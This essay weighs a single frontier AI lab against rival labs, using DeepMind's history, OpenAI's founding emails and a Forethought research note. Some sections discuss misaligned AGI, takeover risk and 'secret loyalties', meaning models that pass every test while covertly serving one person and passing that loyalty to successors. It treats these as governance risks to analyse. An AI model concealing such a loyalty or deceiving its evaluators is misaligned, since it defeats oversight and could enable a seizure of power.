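# Whether frontier AI research should be concentrated in one lab, and what DeepMind's history shows

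## What a single-lab effort would be, and where DeepMind comes in

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that Google has owned since 2014. Its founders hoped that one careful team would build the most powerful AI. Several rival companies, including Google through DeepMind, are building it instead. AI developers and the people who want to regulate them still disagree about whether leaving the work to one careful team would have been better, and whether anyone should try to arrange that now.

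### Frontier labs and AGI

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. A model is a very large mathematical function whose internal values a computer repeatedly adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. For the language models behind chatbots, most of that data is text from the internet. Human testers then rate the model's answers, and further training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. Before release, a careful lab has people try to make the model behave dangerously, which the industry calls red-teaming. The lab then opens the model to a small group of users before releasing it to the public. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, favoured that order in an interview, according to *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

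All this takes researchers, money and compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run models. The sums were once small. In a conversation at Stanford, whose transcript McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled that DeepMind started with a couple of million dollars and that its founders drew no salary. Anthropic, a rival lab in San Francisco, now deals in far larger sums. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's filing for its public share offering as showing that it had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion of it, and had committed itself to roughly $800 billion of compute. A month later, in *AI*, Michael Parekh (2026) put the commitments at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for its competitor OpenAI. The two figures for Anthropic differ, but either is more than five times what the company had raised. Costs on that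 scale already limit how many frontier labs there can be.

Any plan for a single lab has to account for researchers, who are harder to keep than chips because they can leave to join or start another lab. In August 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported that several of Google's top researchers had left for competing labs, including a co-lead of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

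DeepMind set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a goal its main rivals now share. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (2026) describes AGI as computers that match or surpass humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Hassabis's definition is slightly stricter. In Versolexis' interview transcript *Demis Hassabis*, he defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has", because the brain is the only proof anyone has that general intelligence is possible. A model could meet the first definition but not the second, so people who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI. Who builds AGI matters a good deal if the forecast Hassabis gave at Stanford is even partly right. He expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year, and guessed that it would have ten times the impact of the Industrial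 Revolution at ten times the speed.

### DeepMind and its owner

DeepMind had three founders. Hassabis was a chess prodigy and video game developer who trained as a neuroscientist. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, is still at the lab. Mustafa Suleyman left and is now chief executive of Microsoft AI, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its holding company, Alphabet, also matters throughout.

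The lab's ownership and management changed as follows:

- November 2010: Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- January 2014: Google buys it. Hassabis turns down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook (now Meta), according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026).
- April 2023: Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research team, to form Google DeepMind.
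- August 2026: Hassabis hands over day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, who reports to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced the change to staff. Hassabis becomes chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet.

Google is DeepMind's corporate parent, meaning it owns the lab and supplies its money and computers. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about a recent history of the lab, concludes that Hassabis chose Google as the buyer mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute.

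Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is the main account of what the founders wanted. It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and on the testimony of detractors, including Suleyman, from whom Hassabis is now estranged. Even so, most of the evidence about "the founders" is about Hassabis, who was looking back after the plan had failed.

### Four things that "one lab" can mean

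People who argue for "one lab" do not always mean the same arrangement, and an argument that works for one version can fail for another.

In the narrowest sense, a single-lab effort means one team inside a company. Google had two large AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them in 2023. OpenAI and other labs outside Google carried on as before.

A single-lab effort can also mean one company with no rivals at the frontier. A company might reach that position by advancing faster than the others, buying them, or persuading them to join it or stay out of the field. This could happen without anyone planning it or any government approving it.

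A government would run a national project, or at least organise and fund it. The standard comparison is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. At Stanford, Hassabis distinguished between two races now under way, one between companies and another between countries, chiefly the United States and China. A national project would end the race between companies only within its own country, and it would not change the race between countries.

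In an international project, several states would fund and govern one laboratory together, as European states do at CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. This version could end both races by agreement, but only if the leading countries joined, which is a lot to assume.

In a single-lab effort, one organisation does all frontier AI research in a country, a bloc or the world. A company without rivals would qualify, as would a national or international project. Google DeepMind does not qualify because it has rivals, however thoroughly Google has merged its teams.

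Hassabis's first vision was closest to a single team without rivals. *Book review* quotes Mallaby's description of a band of elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on safe superintelligence. It drew partly on the Manhattan Project's camp in New Mexico and partly on the space station in the science fiction novel *Ender's Game*. Mallaby calls this the "singleton" idea, that one effort should build AGI. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used the word more broadly, for a world with one top-level decision-maker. One lab could build AGI without creating such a world.) Hassabis seems to have taken the seclusion and the gathering of talent from the Manhattan Project, rather than government ownership. The idea was more a hope than a plan, since by Mallaby's account it came up in conversation from time to time.

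Hassabis tried at least once to act on it. *williamkiely's shortform*, on LessWrong, reproduces a passage describing a private meeting in 2015 at the California headquarters of Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind. Hassabis let Musk convene the meeting, partly to promote the singleton idea and partly "to lock in potential rivals". The second reason makes sense only if the aim was to have no rivals. Musk went on to found OpenAI with Sam Altman.

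Hassabis's later proposals concern an international project. *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast* summarises an interview in which he describes a "CERN for AI" as the best path for the last few years before AGI. Versions of "one lab" therefore also differ in timing, since labs could compete for a decade and pool their work only at the end. At Stanford in 2026, Hassabis said with regret that, given a magic wand, he would have had AGI built in a research facility, "perhaps like a CERN".

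The name "CERN for AI" also covers a different proposal. Mallaby told Yascha Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that the CERN Hassabis has long advocated is a multilateral governing body, which would set AI policies for national governments to enforce. Such a body would regulate rival labs, whereas a single-lab effort would close or absorb them. The governing body therefore belongs with proposals for a common rule, a limit on speed or risk that binds every lab at once. So does Hassabis's more recent plan for a standards body that would test frontier models from across the industry. M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, reported that other AI leaders had endorsed this plan, but that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down.

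### How far the field is from one lab

Three American developers lead at the end of 2026: Google DeepMind with Gemini, OpenAI with ChatGPT and the models behind it, and Anthropic with Claude. Meta and xAI, Musk's later AI company, trail them in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* mentions that the rocket maker SpaceX now owns xAI. Microsoft has its own AI division under Suleyman. The Chinese developers include Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance. Europe's best-known developer is France's Mistral, which Mallaby does not place at the frontier.

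Which of them is ahead depends on the measure. 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), an item on a Chinese financial news site, gives the mid-November standings on Arena, a website that ranks models by blind votes. Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1526 points and its sibling Gemini 4 Argon second with 1522, a gap within the margin of error. On the board for front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites and apps, the best Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, in twelfth place. Yet ten days later Parekh left Google out, calling the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI, level on model quality and each worth more than a trillion dollars. The votes record which answers people like, while Parekh was also weighing revenue, market value and compute. Positions also shift within months. In August, Axios had described Google as struggling to keep pace with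 both rivals.

The number of labs has not been falling either. As Mallaby pointed out to Mounk, OpenAI's founders meant it to be safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, left with several colleagues to start another company, Discovery Loop, with Google as an investor. Google's 2023 merger and SpaceX's absorption of xAI consolidated ownership somewhat, but neither removed a serious competitor. It is also easier now for a leading lab to finance itself independently. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). DeepMind needed a buyer in 2014 to pay for its computers, but a lab worth over a trillion dollars does not need one and would be hard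 for anybody to absorb.

### Speed, safety and control

The case for one lab, the case for rivals and the case for a common rule part ways on three questions.

One question is whether concentrating research in a single lab would speed it up. Pooled researchers and chips might achieve more than scattered ones, since rivals repeat each other's work. But rivals also push each other, and may try approaches that a single management would have turned down. Not everyone wants speed, either. Hassabis thinks the CERN-like route would have delivered AGI perhaps ten years later, and that the delay would have been worth it. So people can favour a single lab for contradictory reasons, some because they expect it to speed research up and others because they expect it to slow research down.

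The founders' hope rested on the question of safety. In February 2025 Hassabis told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. At Stanford the reasoning took the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting even though all would do better by cooperating. Every lab might prefer that all labs took more time over testing, but a lab that does so alone loses ground to the others, so each hurries. A single lab would not face that pressure, but it would also have no competitor to expose its mistakes, and Hassabis's own picture of a CERN depends on the best minds being there to criticise each other's ideas. A large part of the disagreement is over whether colleagues in one lab would criticise each other as hard as rivals do.

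The remaining question is who decides what the lab builds, who may use what it builds, and when it should stop. Depending on the version of "one lab", that might be a corporate parent and its shareholders, a handful of founders, one government, or a committee of governments. Even a fast and safe lab could leave those decisions with very few people. This concern about concentrated power was a practical one from early on. According to williamkiely, Musk helped found OpenAI after Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, argued that Hassabis could not be trusted with AGI.

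## The case for one lab

Hassabis has compared DeepMind to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. At an event transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby recalled asking him about the lab's first London office. Hassabis replied that the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction at a pedestrian crossing just outside, which suited DeepMind because it was "the new Manhattan Project". The project was also one model for the secluded research centre he imagined. The comparison is awkward because Hassabis wanted to concentrate talent without hurrying, while the Manhattan Project was one side of a feared race with Nazi Germany.

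Supporters of a single lab argue that, without rivals, it would have less reason to hurry and could stop if its researchers saw something alarming. They also say it could bring together the best people and the most chips, and guard them better than several companies could guard theirs. Finally, any project might build a dangerous system by accident, so they argue that having only one project would mean fewer chances for this to happen. One can accept some of these claims and reject others.

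### Without rivals there is no race

According to Mallaby, every early AI lab began with people saying that they must not destroy humanity. The labs still raced each other. Mallaby attributes this to how little the head of one lab can do alone to deliver safety, since the world is no safer if one or two labs are safe and the other eight are not. He concludes that governments should enforce standards on all labs. Supporters of a single lab make the same observation but conclude that only one lab should do frontier research.

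DeepMind's history gives the case for one lab some support. Mallaby told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that when OpenAI started, DeepMind was far ahead and not very worried, and that this didn't change until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Hassabis then told him "this is war". Before ChatGPT, labs had mostly been cautious about releasing new models. Mallaby's book argues that they lost the incentive to move gradually once consumers took to it.

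DeepMind still faces competitive pressure. Google's August 2026 shake-up of the lab followed model delays, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Pichai said the changes would accelerate progress towards AGI, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). A lab with no competitors could have been just as late with much less serious consequences. Still, DeepMind's calm years show only that it felt less pressure, not that it would have spent the extra time on safety.

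One objection is that people inside one organisation compete too. Mallaby says Google's two AI labs competed and did not get on. Teams in a merged project would still want chips, credit and promotion. Defenders can answer that losing is less serious inside one organisation. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the race between companies is "pretty life or death for them". A team that loses an internal contest usually gets reassigned, and a manager above both teams can tell both to wait. That seems right to me in principle, but Google is a poor example, since it merged its labs to catch up with OpenAI.

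Foreign rivals are a bigger problem for the argument, because a single American lab would still have Chinese competitors. Pooling American chips might widen the American lead, and a country with a long lead can slow down near the end without being overtaken. But a single, well-funded American project might also frighten China into speeding up, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. Mallaby doubts that the race has a finishing line at all. Even an AI that could rapidly improve its own code would need data centres, electricity and legal arrangements before it changed much. If he is right, coming second matters less than many people in Silicon Valley think, and countries have less reason to race, however many labs they have.

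### A team with nobody behind it can stop

Without rivals, a lab could take longer to develop AGI. But if AGI will help to cure diseases, the ten extra years that Hassabis would have accepted would be a long wait for people with those diseases.

In the conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis answers that patients would not have had to wait for AGI. Researchers would have turned parts of the general work into specialised systems along the way. His example is AlphaFold, which borrows many ideas from general-purpose AI but does only one job. He says three million researchers around the world use it. On this view, society could have had much of the benefit early and taken its time over the dangerous part.

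AlphaFold is good evidence that this can work, but it may not be typical. Predicting protein shapes had a clear measure of success and about 150,000 known structures that other scientists had spent fifty years collecting. Many diseases have neither. Hassabis himself said that there should be twenty AlphaFolds by now. Chatbots may have drawn money and people away from such work, as he suggests, but problems like protein folding may also be rare. If they are, the ten-year delay would have done more harm than he allows.

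There is also a difference between being able to stop and wanting to. Scientists have their own reasons to carry on. Mallaby's book has the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton telling Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, and that he kept working on it because the prospect of discovery was too sweet. The Manhattan Project is not encouraging here either. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb that July. (The war with Japan was still going on, so the scientists had not run out of enemies, but the rival they had feared in the laboratory was gone.)

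A defender would say that having a single lab at least makes it possible to stop the research, which is a real advantage. But the lab would also need someone with the authority to stop it and a reason to do so, and having no rivals doesn't provide either.

### Pooling people and chips

Hassabis's main argument for pooling research in one lab is that researchers would be more careful, testing systems properly and understanding each step before taking the next.

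Competition hinders this because labs keep their findings secret. People at the top AI labs tend to say that secrecy makes no difference to progress, since researchers change employers so often that the labs might as well publish. Hassabis disagrees, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, though he did not quantify the effect. The argument about researchers changing employers concerns capabilities and seems weaker for safety, because a scientist who moves to a rival brings know-how but does not give outsiders a way to inspect the old employer's model.

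If all frontier research happens in one lab, everyone depends on that lab's judgement about what is worth trying, and more openness would not fix this. Hassabis says that probably his only scientific surprise in fifteen years was how well transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, worked on language. Around 2019, DeepMind underestimated how much these models would improve with more data and chips, and it fell behind for a while. If it had been the only lab, chatbots would probably have come later. Hassabis might not mind that much, since he would have preferred a slower route. But a lab that can misjudge how well a method will work can also misjudge its dangers, and then a slower route helps only if somebody notices the mistake.

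### Guarding one site

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who steals the file and has enough chips can run the model and strip out its safeguards. Supporters of a single project argue that it would be harder to steal from because it would have one set of software to check instead of one per lab, and more money to spend on checking it. With several labs, a thief can pick the one with the worst security.

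Suppose, for illustration, that a foreign intelligence service has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If it had to divide its effort among three labs, its chance at each might fall to 33%. It would still have about a 70% chance of succeeding at one or more of them, because it would fail at all three only 30% of the time (0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67).

That result depends on the break-ins being independent. If the three labs use similar software, a thief might be able to break into all of them or none, and the overall chance of theft would then be closer to 33%, lower than the single project's 50%. The example also assumes that a single project attracts no extra attention, but a government that learned of a rival's only national AGI project would probably attack it sooner and harder. If that raised the thief's chance of success from 50% to 70%, the single project would lose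 its advantage.

A merged project could also be harder to protect from spies because it might have more staff. Three labs with 100 employees each have 300 people whom a spy could bribe or trick. If a government merged them and increased funding to beat China, the new project might have 1,000. Defenders of a single lab reply that the comparison is unfair, because one organisation should be easier to protect than three with the same total staff and budget. They are right, but few people who propose a national project expect the budget to stay the same.

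Defenders also point out that a model stolen early would be weaker, so the theft would do less harm. This helps only if good security is in place before models become dangerous. A single project that moves faster might reach that point sooner, with less time to prepare.

The security argument also depends on who is trying to steal the models. Better security at one site would probably keep out criminals and smaller states, which lack the skill to get past it. China has the skill, and a single American project would give it a stronger motive. So the security argument is more convincing if the goal is to stop powerful models from spreading widely than if it is to keep them from China.

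### Fewer draws from the urn

Some people who want fewer projects make an argument that would hold even if labs weren't racing. They compare building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned systems, which do what their developers intend, and others are misaligned systems, which pursue something else. Nobody can tell for certain which kind a ball is before drawing it, so each additional project is another chance of drawing a misaligned one.

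If each of *n* projects independently has a probability *p* of producing a catastrophically misaligned system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% risk per project, that is 5% for one project, 14% for three and 23% for five. Racing increases the danger because hurried labs build systems more often and neglect safety, which makes each one more likely to be catastrophically misaligned.

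The case for one lab also assumes that a misaligned AGI would do more harm than an aligned one could repair. Its supporters think attack is easier than defence. People are easy to kill and cannot be brought back, a few threats against the right officials might be enough to gain control, and engineered pandemics seem easier to start than to stop. If so, building an aligned AGI three months before somebody else builds a misaligned one would not give much protection. The sensible policy would be to build AGIs rarely, inspect each one, and use any aligned ones for safety research that makes the next more likely to be aligned before building it.

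I think the arithmetic is less decisive than it looks. Labs train their models in similar ways, so a fault in the common method could appear in all of them or in none. In the extreme case, five labs would be hardly riskier than one. Each new system also counts as a draw, and one lab can build many. A lab that trained two frontier models a year for ten years would draw twenty times. So the urn argument supports a single lab only if that lab would build fewer systems than several labs combined.

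Critics also argue that having several labs could make AI safer, because a single responsible one might find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or produce convincing evidence that the standard training methods are dangerous. Even showing that careful development is commercially viable would take away the other labs' excuses for not doing it. If two labs out of five solve alignment, the world has a solution that the other three have yet to adopt, whereas a lone lab with a two-in-five chance of success would probably leave the world without one. A misaligned system might also do less damage if powerful aligned systems existed.

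One defender of the urn argument granted that a shared solution had about a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, but doubted that a company would give its competitors such valuable knowledge. The defender also guessed that fewer than 500 people could check whether the solution worked. Critics answered that everyone else could defer to those people or to a regulator, as they do on other technical safety questions.

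The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. About two years ago, the critic who preferred several labs thought that one good lab would outweigh the bad ones for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. That view suggests reducing the number of projects as AI becomes more dangerous, which is close to Hassabis's hope that labs would pool their work only for the last stretch before AGI.

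A single lab would still have to catch its own mistakes. DeepMind faced a serious internal disagreement over AlphaFold after two years of work, when it had the best protein-folding system in the world. The head of the team wanted to declare victory because he thought the accuracy Hassabis wanted was impossible. Hassabis sat in on the scientists' meetings, judged that they still had plenty of ideas, and replaced him. The new leader's success showed that Hassabis was right. Experiments could settle that dispute, but when people in a lab disagree about whether a model is safe to build, the first clear evidence might be an accident.

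Hassabis is also unusually persuasive, which does not always help. Colleagues at Elixir, his earlier video game company, called him the Jedi. Mallaby says that a demo of one of its games crashed at the industry's biggest festival, but the backers funded it anyway because Hassabis told such a good story. By Mallaby's account, Hassabis then caused the company to fail by demanding too much of its engineers.

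A defender could answer that a single institution can build in criticism. CERN has two large general-purpose detectors, run by separate teams that check each other's results, and both teams found the Higgs boson in 2012. An AI lab could set up rival safety teams in the same way. This would deliberately reintroduce some competition, which seems sensible, but the lab would have to make sure the teams competed to find faults rather than to finish first.

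### The SpaceX meeting

DeepMind tried to put the idea into practice at the meeting of its safety board that Musk hosted at SpaceX's headquarters in August 2015. Google co-founder Larry Page and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also attended. The attendees agreed on nothing, and within months Musk and Hoffman were backing OpenAI. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that the two had come as guests, listened to DeepMind's plans, and used what they heard to double-cross him.

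The people in the room had little reason to trust each other. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind the year before, and Hassabis had turned him down because Musk lacked the computers. Musk was appalled by Page's view that worrying about AI replacing humanity was "speciesist", a prejudice in favour of one's own species. Page's company, Google, owned DeepMind, which was well ahead of everyone else. Whatever Hassabis intended, asking the others to support a single effort meant asking them to leave frontier AI research to Google.

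Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. One failed meeting is weak evidence for that, since a neutral host or a lab that Google did not own might have had a better chance. But to persuade potential rivals to stay out, DeepMind had to tell them what it was doing and why it mattered, which also gave them good reasons to compete.

### What Hassabis wants now

Hassabis still holds this preference. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company in the world agreed to one. "I think so," he replied, according to the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always dreamed that the labs would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close. He sounded more resigned at Stanford later that year.

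Hassabis is actually asking for an industry-wide standards body. Under the plan he published in July 2026, it would be an American body, funded by the labs, that vets their models before release. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reported that it could also coordinate a slowdown if the models became too dangerous. The following month, the Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) described him as using his move away from the daily running of DeepMind to press for independent oversight, and said that he had discussed the proposal with the leaders of other labs. He had wanted one lab to be able to slow down without losing to its rivals, and the plan tries to let the existing companies do this together.

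## The case for several rival labs

Like Hassabis, Sam Altman wanted a Manhattan Project for AI. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to ask whether the firm should start one. Altman had concluded that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong collection of messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

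The case for several labs also starts from the premise that nobody can prevent AGI. If that is true, who owns AGI matters at least as much as how carefully they build it, and a single owner is dangerous even if that owner seems decent.

### A counterweight to Google

A month later, in June 2015, Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The new lab would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman called the distributed version of the future and thought the safest. Musk replied, "Agree on all", about two months before he hosted DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX. Hassabis may have been right to feel double-crossed, but Musk did not get the idea of a rival lab from that meeting.

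The plan was less distributed than it sounds. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk and three technology billionaires: Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

OpenAI launched as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. Its announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), promised AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, excerpted in *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, Musk said that one could have many AIs or a small number, and "we think probably many is good". Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and that together they contain the bad ones. A few months later, Brockman argued more carefully in an email to Musk that if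 many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

Critics objected almost at once. Scott Alexander quoted the same interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), and somebody sent Musk the post three weeks after the launch. Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to lead OpenAI's science, summarised the worry for his colleagues. If AI improves very suddenly at some point, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps whoever has the most hardware and the fewest scruples. Sutskever argued, and Musk agreed, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant sharing the benefits rather than the science.

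That private concession changes who does the checking. Billions of people can check each other if everyone has the technology, but if a few labs keep it and sell access, the checking falls mostly to those labs. The case for rivals then depends on the labs having roughly equal capabilities.

In February 2016, Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person, and that "That is why we created OpenAI". In a 2023 tweet quoted by Fortune (2023), he still described OpenAI as a "counterweight to Google", though by then he thought Microsoft effectively controlled it. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive both disputed that Microsoft had such control.

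Hoffman reached a similar view without any quarrel with DeepMind. Besides backing OpenAI, he pledged $1 billion to help DeepMind become independent of Google, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). He supported both because he thought the technology should not entrench a monopoly, and an independent DeepMind would have been one more strong lab outside Google.

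### The letter of September 2017

A rival lab can act as a check on the leader only if it has enough resources to compete. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips, the processors that train most AI models. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. Its founders concluded that they needed billions of dollars and would have to set up a for-profit company to raise the money. The negotiations over who would run that company produced the clearest statement of the case against a single controller.

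OpenAI (2024) published many of the messages while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Brockman that Musk seemed fairly firm about holding 50% to 60% of the shares. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. He outlined a board of up to sixteen people on which he would have a quarter of the influence.

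On 20 September Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told Musk that this structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed because all three feared that "Demis could create an AGI dictatorship", and argued that it therefore made no sense to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, and they did not accuse him of planning to. They worried that he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary". The same reasoning applies to anyone who might run a single lab, including Hassabis, whose intentions may have been excellent, so it is a reason to distrust the position itself.

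Musk had also told the two that their ability to leave was their greatest power over him. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter far more than any individual in it. This is a serious problem for a single-lab effort, because a scientist who resigned in protest would have to give up frontier research altogether, and the lab would carry on. A frontier lab with rivals can at least lose its best people to them, as Google has.

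In the letter, Sutskever and Brockman also criticised Altman, saying that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement and did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough, and soon said that the earlier offer no longer stood. He left the board in February 2018. Altman became chief executive, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts. The founders had seen the danger in both candidates, yet one of them still took charge, under a corporate structure that OpenAI has since changed more than once.

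OpenAI chose which messages to publish and had an obvious interest in making Musk look power-hungry, but the letter also came out through the court case, in nearly identical wording. The trial settled little about OpenAI's purpose. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claims, but Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the jury did not rule on the merits. According to the German broadcaster DW, Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

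### What happens when the rivals disappear

The founders were arguing about particular people, but Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make the argument in general terms in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a Forethought research note from 2024, updated in March 2025. They ask what would change if the United States and its allies replaced their competing AGI projects with one. China would still have its own, so they are discussing a single lab for a bloc rather than for the world.

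The merged project would start with more money, chips and researchers than any of its predecessors, but it would lose its best-informed critics. People at a rival lab know how models are trained and where faults are likely, and they gain by exposing a competitor's malpractice. Academics and journalists may have the motive but usually lack the expertise or the computers. A project with no competitors would also have less reason to prove that its models serve the public rather than the people who made them.

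The expertise matters most for what Hadshar and Davidson call secret loyalties. A developer could train a model that behaves normally in every test but works for one person at critical moments. Civil servants, soldiers and companies might then rely on it for years. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and some refuse. A model with a secret loyalty would not refuse, and if it helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.

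Rival labs are an imperfect defence against hidden loyalties in an AI model. They can question a competitor's model, as any customer can, but they cannot inspect its weights, and a well-hidden loyalty might never show in its answers. Rivals may help more reliably by giving governments a choice of suppliers. A government that can buy from three labs can use one lab's model to check another's, and a conspirator would have to corrupt all three to be sure of success.

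Competition also widens access to AI, because companies have to sell better products sooner, to more people, for less money. A single project would have much less reason to do so. It could keep its most capable system for itself and offer outsiders something older, or nothing. That would only be an annoyance with today's chatbots, but Forethought is concerned with much more powerful systems, which would let people do things nobody can do now. If only one organisation had them, everybody else would be weaker by comparison, including the courts, newspapers and political parties that normally resist a takeover.

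Competition does not guarantee access, since a lab with patient investors could still hold back its best model. But the leading labs can hardly pay for their compute without selling what they build.

Finally, a single project would become closer to the government. Washington will probably work closely with AGI developers however many there are, but the president and officials have limited attention and could involve themselves more deeply in one project than in five. The single project would gain state resources unrelated to AI and be less able to refuse the government's requests. If there were several labs, a president who wanted AI for an illegal purpose would need to win over or defeat several organisations, and a lab head with the same ambition would face a government that had other suppliers.

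This last step is weaker than the others if the government takes over every lab at once. Brockman expected something similar for OpenAI. In July 2017 he listed the stages he thought it must go through: a research non-profit, then a for-profit company that also made hardware, then a "Government project", with question marks for the date. Companies under the same emergency order would not be independent in any useful sense. Still, a government would find it harder to seize several large companies quietly than to misuse a project it already ran.

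The steps reinforce each other. A small group inside a single project could have the best AI in the West, secretly make it loyal to themselves with few experts around to notice, and already be close to the people who command the army. Hadshar and Davidson think this raises the risk of a coup in the United States and, at worst, a permanent dictatorship. Even without a coup, they think that if few people have much influence over the future, humanity will probably explore fewer ideas about how to live, and most people will have less chance to flourish.

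### How confident the authors are

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that "it's very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad". Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that it is "probably net bad, because of risks from power concentration". They are more confident that nobody should be very sure centralising would be good.

They make this guess because they expect a single project to greatly increase the concentration of power and bring only modest benefits. China would probably react to a single Western project by speeding up and trying harder to steal its models. They think regulation could limit the worst of the racing between Western labs, and that competition would sometimes push labs to be safer. The US government could also help several labs protect their models, or order them to do so.

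Forethought lists the main ways in which this could be wrong:

- Only a centralised project might be able to achieve good enough security.
- Regulation might do very little to reduce dangerous racing between Western labs.
- China might not speed up as much as the United States would, perhaps for lack of chips.
- Someone might design a single project that reliably sold advanced AI to outsiders and kept the risk of a coup low. The authors had seen nothing very convincing.
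- An AI takeover, or the spread of technologies that could end the world, might be so likely and so bad that it outweighs the danger of concentrated power.
- A really good centralised project might become politically achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects might turn out to be bad.
- Centralisation might be more or less inevitable, in which case arguing against it is pointless.

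Different estimates of the risk of AI takeover probably explain much of the disagreement with people who want one lab. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many other estimates. Someone who thought the chance was 50%, and that ending the race would halve it, could accept their whole argument about power and still choose a single lab. They admit they have not modelled this trade-off.

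The rising cost of frontier AI reduces the number of labs the market can support, but it leaves room for a second as long as total revenue is more than double the cost of training. Suppose that training an AGI costs $100 billion and that selling its services brings in $250 billion. Two labs that split the market evenly would each receive $125 billion and make a profit, while three would each receive about $83 billion and lose money. It would be cheaper for society to pay for the training once, unless competition produced enough extra innovation to justify paying twice. American antitrust law also discourages monopolies. So far the number of serious competitors has not fallen, which supports the view that centralisation is not inevitable, though two or three labs are far fewer than the many AIs that Musk wanted.

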